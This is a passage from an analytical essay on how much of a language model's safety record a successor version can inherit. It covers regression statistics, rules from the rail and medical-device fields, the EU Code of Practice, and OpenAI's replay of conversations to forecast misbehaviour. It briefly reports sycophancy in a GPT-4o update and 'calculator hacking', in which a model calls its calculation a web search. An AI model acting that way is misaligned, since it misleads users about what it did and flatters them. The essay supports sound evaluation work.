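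The published comparisons of 2025 and 2026 include both improvements and regressions. In OpenAI's preliminary tests on live traffic, GPT-5's fast model was much less sycophantic than GPT-4o. This is strong evidence for a high c for sycophancy, because OpenAI compared the old default with its successor on real requests. But the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 had made sycophancy worse.

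Anthropic's tests at first missed both the serving faults of summer 2025 and the harm done by the word limit in Claude Code's prompt in April 2026. A provider that had set c from its own test results would have set it too high both times.

These regressions happened within a named version, so they don't show how often a full release makes things worse. A full release usually changes more, so it has more chances to fix faults and to introduce them. Nobody can estimate the frequency of regressions from a few cases that became public because they were large or because users complained.

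Littlewood and colleagues discuss other grounds for c, mainly for conventional software. Bug fixes succeed more often than they make things worse, so c should be above 50%, and an assessor could use 50% as a cautious value. Extra runtime checks could justify a much higher value, as could a mathematical analysis that covers every path through a program. Nobody can analyse every path through a large language model. Retraining a model to fix one fault may also change its answers to unrelated requests, so even a value of 50% needs evidence.

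Testers can compare two versions directly on common failures, but comparing them on rare failures takes many more judged answers. Suppose the old version fails on one request in 10,000 and the new version fails on two in 10,000. A tester would need about 185,000 judged answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. A standard benchmark with a few thousand questions could show that the new version is better at ordinary work without detecting that this failure had doubled.

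The value of c matters less once the new version has itself been used without failing. The table gives the new version's worst-case expected failures per 10,000 uses, calculated by Littlewood and colleagues' method for an old version known to fail once in 10,000 uses.

| Clean uses of the new version | c = 50% | c = 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | 501 |
| 10 | 263 | 19 |
| 100 | 29 | 2.9 |
| 1,000 | 3.8 | 1.2 |
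| 10,000 | 1.3 | 1.0 |

After 10,000 uses without a failure, an assessor who was only 50% sure of the improvement is almost as well off as one who was 95% sure. These results assume that the uses are independent and that none of them fails. Salako and colleagues also consider only failure-free records, because engineers usually repair a critical system after a software failure and assess it again from scratch. Chatbots stay in service after many kinds of failure, so the method suits rare and serious hazards better than everyday mistakes.

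In the illustrative estimate, the default model receives 12,000 messages about medical emergencies each day. If people noticed every failure at once, it could collect 1,000 clean uses in two hours, and a low initial c would soon matter little. If they noticed only one failure in ten, the same evidence would take 10,000 messages, or 20 hours. The specialist model receives only 150 relevant messages a day, so it would need 67 days to collect 10,000, but its successor arrives after 60. The case for its safety would depend heavily on c throughout those 60 days.

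## When a changed model may keep its predecessor's record

Makers of railway signals, medical devices and industrial safety systems also change their products, and regulators have had to decide how much of an old product's record or approval the changed one may keep. Some rules count operating time, and others compare the changed product with the old one.

### Rules for changed products

A "proven in use" argument relies on a product's service history. In *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*, Schäbe and Braband (2015) explain that engineers need one to use an existing product in a new setting or at a stricter safety level. The table gives the figures Schäbe and Braband cite from two standards, and then two rules that Littlewood and colleagues describe. Safety levels run from 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest.

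| Rule | What the applicant has to show |
|---|---|
| IEC 61508, safety-related electronic systems | For level 1, 300,000 operating hours without a dangerous failure |
| EN 50129, railway signalling | For levels 3 and 4, a recommended 1 million operating hours and at least two years' experience with different equipment, with a safety analysis and detailed records of even minor changes |
| 510(k), US medical devices | The new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market |
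| "Globally at least equivalent", French railways | The changed system is at least as safe as the system was before the change |

The 300,000 hours match the rule of three, which gives an upper limit of one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours. EN 50129 does not explain its figure of a million hours. If each message again counts as a minute of operation, a popular chatbot's default model, with 1.2 billion messages a day, would reach a million hours in 72 minutes.

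The two years are much harder to reach. Of the 12 versions in the earlier table with a known shutdown date, the longest-lived lasts 504 days. Calendar time matters because some conditions, such as the weeks before a tax deadline, occur only once a year, no matter how many messages a model answers.

Schäbe and Braband show that if a product has many rare, independent faults, and its surroundings trigger them at random, failures arrive at a constant average rate regardless of the software's internal structure. An assessor can then use the product's record only if it comes from surroundings typical of future use and includes every failure and all time in and out of service. Schäbe and Braband add that a component with a bug fix usually has to count as a different component. By that standard, a retrained model starts with no record, and a model with a rewritten system prompt probably does too.

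A record can also lose its value when the software stays the same. The Ariane 4 rocket's guidance software worked without error in 116 missions, and engineers reused it in Ariane 5. The new rocket gained sideways speed faster, so a number exceeded the range the software could handle, and the first flight failed on 4 June 1996. A language model faces a similar change when its provider switches off a router and sends the model harder questions.

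Under the 510(k) and French rules, the applicant can compare two products instead of counting hours. But the applicant still has to show that they are equivalent, and for rare failures this can take as much evidence as assessing the new product from scratch.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The European Union has a comparison rule written for AI models. It is in the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which sets out how companies that sign the code can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The chapter covers "systemic" risks, such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks, mass manipulation and loss of human control over a model.

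A signatory may treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model if it meets three conditions for the risk in question:

- The signatory foresees no materially different way in which the model could cause the harm.
- The model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error or small gains that don't materially raise the risk.
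- The signatory knows of no difference in design, behaviour or safeguards that could be expected to raise the risk materially.

The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 or have gone through a full risk assessment. The signatory must also know the model well and have no other good reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The Code sets no minimum amount of use, so a model could serve as the reference after a week on the market.

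A model that qualifies doesn't need outside evaluators for that risk. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, its developer may also be exempt from publishing summaries of its safety reports. If the reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the assessments it skipped. If the developer releases a model every two months, the qualifying model could have three successors by then.

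The benchmark condition shows that this rule is very different from a claim that the new model is at least as reliable as the old one. A weaker model usually poses less systemic risk because it gives less help to an attacker, but its lower scores suggest that it will make more mistakes in everyday work. The rule suits a small, cheap version of an assessed flagship, but a new flagship would rarely qualify because it normally scores higher.

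Signatories must also keep a Model Report, which explains why they consider the model's risks acceptable. They must update it when something materially undermines that explanation. Possible causes include further training, access to new tools, more computation per answer, a material change in how people use the model, and a serious incident involving it or a similar model. If the cause is a deliberate change, the signatory must finish the new assessment and update the report before releasing the change, though it can reuse the parts of earlier assessments that still apply.

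The most capable models on the market also need an updated report every six months, unless the model hasn't changed, a more capable one will follow in less than a month, or it counts as similarly safe for every identified risk. If a successor came out about every two months, most versions would be replaced as the newest before that update was due. How often a version is reassessed while most people are using it therefore depends largely on which changes the signatory considers material.

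### Three triggers for a new evaluation

Abraham and Bucknall object that rules of this kind rarely define "material" in terms of behaviour. They propose three triggers instead, each with its own consequence.

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A benchmark shift beyond a set threshold, a significant change in refusals on a fixed set of safety tests, or a new dangerous capability | Evaluate the model fully again |
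| Drift | A measurable change in answers to a large, fixed set of prompts | Update the documentation |
| Component | A change to the system prompt, classifiers, retrieval, routing, tools, computation per answer or tokenizer (the part that splits text into tokens) | Log and disclose the change within a fixed time |

The changes to Claude Code in spring 2026 show how this might work. Lowering the default effort and adding the 100-word limit to the system prompt would both have set off the component trigger. The memory bug is a less clear case, since Anthropic did not know it had changed how the model handled its earlier reasoning. A drift test might have caught the bug, but only if it included sessions that had been idle for more than an hour.

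Abraham and Bucknall offer their thresholds only as illustrations and leave open which behaviours matter and how much drift is too much. Providers could also tune a model to pass the fixed prompts while its other answers changed. Changing the prompts regularly, or giving secret prompts to trusted outsiders, would reduce this problem but not remove it. The proposal fits hosted services better than open-weight models, which anyone can modify after release.

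Providers may not allow outsiders to run the tests at all. Six of the nine providers in Abraham and Bucknall's sample restrict benchmarking in their terms of service, either directly or through clauses about competing products. Abraham and Bucknall therefore want legal protection for good-faith tests in the public interest.

A record-keeper could use the triggers to identify when a configuration had changed, but not how much of the old record still applied. A drift test, like a standard benchmark, could also miss a change in how often a rare failure occurs.

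### Replaying old conversations

Developers hold millions of real requests and can give them to a new model before release. Makers of rockets and signals mostly lack this kind of evidence. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes how OpenAI does this. OpenAI takes a random sample of ChatGPT conversations with the current model, removes everything after a user's message, and has the new model write the next answer. Another model then checks the answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about tools. After release, OpenAI runs the same checks on real traffic to see how well the earlier results predicted the new model's behaviour.

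OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) uses about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering the Thinking models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. It reports a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5. For a true rate of 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 7.

The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator but presents this as a web search. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the replay system and the real service. If the two had matched perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

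This is encouraging, because that remaining error comes from the change in conversations between one model and the next. But all the models belonged to one series and did much the same job. A model with new abilities may attract requests that don't appear in old conversations. The replay also stops after one answer, so it can't show whether a user would have believed a mistake, corrected it or asked something riskier next. In early trials, simulating more turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

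The sample also excludes business accounts, the API, Codex, conversations with attached files, and users who don't allow OpenAI to use their data for improving models. A forecast that is accurate for the remaining conversations may not hold for a company that regularly uploads contracts.

Agent tasks are the hardest to replay because an unreleased model with access to live systems could do the damage the test is meant to predict. For about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tools' responses. A judge model compared a real session with a simulated one and had to pick the real one. At first it chose wrongly only 11.6% of the time. Once the simulator could use the original code, past tool responses and read-only access to network services, the error rate rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing.

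### Replay and rare failures

OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A random sample also tests rare situations poorly. If one message in 100,000 concerns a medical emergency, a million replayed messages include only about ten such messages. Ten good answers would support an upper limit of 26% on the failure rate in emergencies.

A provider could instead replay only the emergencies. The default model in the illustrative estimate received 360,000 of them in 30 days. If its successor answered them all without a failure, the rule of three would put an upper limit of about 8 per million on its failure rate in emergencies before it was released. Williams and colleagues suggest a less selective version, in which the developer samples risky conversations more heavily and then corrects the estimate for the oversampling.

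Someone would still have to check 360,000 answers. If a grading model wrongly flagged one good answer in 1,000, people would have only 360 false alarms to read, but they would never see the failures it missed. A targeted replay still makes better use of the predecessor's requests than pooling the two records does, because it tests the new model on those requests instead of assuming that it is as good as the old one.

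### Challenging prompts and old failure rates

OpenAI's system cards also compare versions on Challenging Prompts, which are real requests that led to misbehaviour in the past. Williams and colleagues tested whether such comparisons predict what happens after release. Among 13 cases in which the real rate of some misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the Challenging Prompts correctly predicted the direction in seven, little better than chance, while the replay did so in 12.

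How developers choose these prompts may explain part of the difference. Suppose an old and a new model each fail on one request in 1,000, but on different requests. A test built from the old model's failures would make the new model look almost perfect, although users would see as many failures as before. Such prompts are still useful for checking whether a developer has fixed known problems.

More simply still, the developer can cite the earlier deployment directly and assume that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. Williams and colleagues included this forecast as a baseline, and it did surprisingly well. For GPT-5.4, the replay was more accurate than the baseline in 11 of 20 categories but no more accurate on average across all 20. Among the 11 categories where rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay was more accurate in eight.

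Old rates predicted new ones well because many of them hardly changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but they can't predict a failure that the old model never had. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, so a forecast based on GPT-5's record would have put its rate at zero. Williams and colleagues established that replaying conversations through GPT-5.1 would have revealed the problem before release, but they did so only after the release, and calculator hacking is their only example of a new kind of misalignment.

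They also found that the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more while one model was in service than between that model and the next. The largest changes, though, tended to come with new models. OpenAI changed system prompts and other settings while models were in service, which may explain some of the variation. Whatever the cause, a model's average rate over two months can be a poor guide to its rate in the last week, and the study suggests using the most recent conversations for a replay.

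People outside the company can run a weaker version of this test with public data. When Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. That is accurate enough to rank common problems roughly, but WildChat has few of the long tool-using tasks that people now give to agents.

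### Longer records and clearer labels

Pinning a snapshot protects a customer from a silent switch to new weights. The use a version receives after its replacement adds little to its overall record, but the extra time can be much more useful to a customer who pins it. A company that gives GPT-5 1,000 independent tasks a day will have given it 491,000 by the time OpenAI shuts the model down. If none has failed, the upper limit on the failure rate is 6 per million. OpenAI says developers may "in some cases" be able to buy dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date. Another year without a failure would lower the company's limit to 3.5 per million, and a record of its own tasks would match its needs better than anyone else's record could.

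Cost gives providers a reason not to keep every old model available. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* estimates that this cost grows roughly in proportion to the number of models. After retiring Opus 3 in January 2026, Anthropic kept it available to paying users of claude.ai and, on request, through the API. The company chose Opus 3 partly because users and researchers were fond of it, and has not promised to do the same for later models.

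Better labels would take less work. Replicate identifies each deployment exactly with a content hash, and customers can still call older versions by their hash. A closed provider could publish one hash for its weights and another for its system prompt without revealing either. Customers would have to trust that the hashes came from the files in use, as they now trust the model name in an API response. But if a record-keeper trusts the provider, even a simple label is enough to separate one configuration's failures from another's.

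Incident reports need the same labels. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires signatories to report which model was involved, when the incident began and ended, and what caused it, as far as they know. They must send a first report within two to 15 days of learning of their model's involvement, depending on the harm, and keep the documentation for at least five years, which is long enough to add failures that come to light late. But a family name such as "GPT-5" might satisfy the requirement to name the model, and signatories don't have to state how much use the version had received, so a regulator could count incidents but not calculate a rate.

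Requiring a minimum observation time before a version becomes the default would give it its own record sooner. If a provider gives the new version a random tenth of the default model's traffic for 14 days, the version receives 16,800 messages about emergencies. If nobody sees a failure in them, the upper limit on its failure rate is 1 in 5,600. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, about 17 people would get a bad answer in those 14 days, compared with about 170 if the version had become the default on the first day.

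A fourteen-day trial is too short if failures are reported slowly. If reports take ten days and only one failure in ten is noticed, the same trial supports an upper limit on the failure rate of only 1 in 160. A provider could set the minimum trial length in relevant messages instead of days, then add time for the usual reporting delay.

### When a fix is worth the lost evidence

All these measures favour keeping a version longer, but that also means keeping its known faults longer. Better statistics would not have justified leaving OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update in place for another two months.

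Whether a fix helps depends on how often the fault causes failures and how likely the fix is to introduce a new fault. In the IBM study that Zhao cites, many faults each caused a failure only once in 5,000 years. Suppose any fix has a 1% chance of introducing a fault that causes a failure every five years. On average, each fix then adds 0.002 failures a year. Removing a 5,000-year fault prevents only 0.0002 failures a year, a tenth of what the fix adds, while removing a five-year fault prevents 0.2, which is 100 times what the fix adds. Under these assumptions, a fix is worth making if the fault causes a failure more often than once in 500 years.

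The lost evidence can be compared with the benefit in a similar way. Suppose the old version has handled N relevant messages, its one known fault causes failures at rate f, and nobody has seen any other failure. If the provider leaves it in service for x more messages, again with no other failure, its upper limit will be f + 3/(N + x). If the provider fixes the fault and throws away the old record, the new version's limit after x clean messages is 3/x. The new version overtakes the old one when

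f = 3N / (x · (N + x)).

The table applies this to the default and specialist models from the illustrative estimate, assuming that a fix after 30 days removes the fault completely and that people notice every failure immediately.

| Failures from the known fault, per million relevant messages | Default model overtakes after | Specialist model overtakes after |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6 hours | 14 days |
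| 100 | 2.3 days | 64 days |
| 10 | 16 days | 230 days |
| 1 | 73 days | 2.1 years |

If the fixed version stays in service for 60 days, the fix makes up for the lost evidence when the fault causes more than about 1.4 failures per million relevant messages in the default model, or about 110 per million in the specialist. A provider should therefore be slower to replace a lightly used model over a small fault. But these thresholds concern what the provider can demonstrate. Users benefit from a successful fix on the first day, so a provider may reasonably fix a rarer fault if it could kill someone.

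A provider can also fix faults in ways that lose less evidence. In the default model, fixing a single fault that causes one failure per million takes 73 days to justify, but fixing five such faults in one release takes only 27. Adding a classifier or restoring an earlier configuration also discards less of the record than retraining does.

The calculation doesn't work for weaknesses that people exploit on purpose. A way around a model's safeguards may cause no failures in 360,000 messages because nobody knows about it, then cause hundreds on the day someone publishes it. The past failure rate is then a poor guide to how much harm waiting would do, and the provider has to act before it can collect much evidence about the fix.
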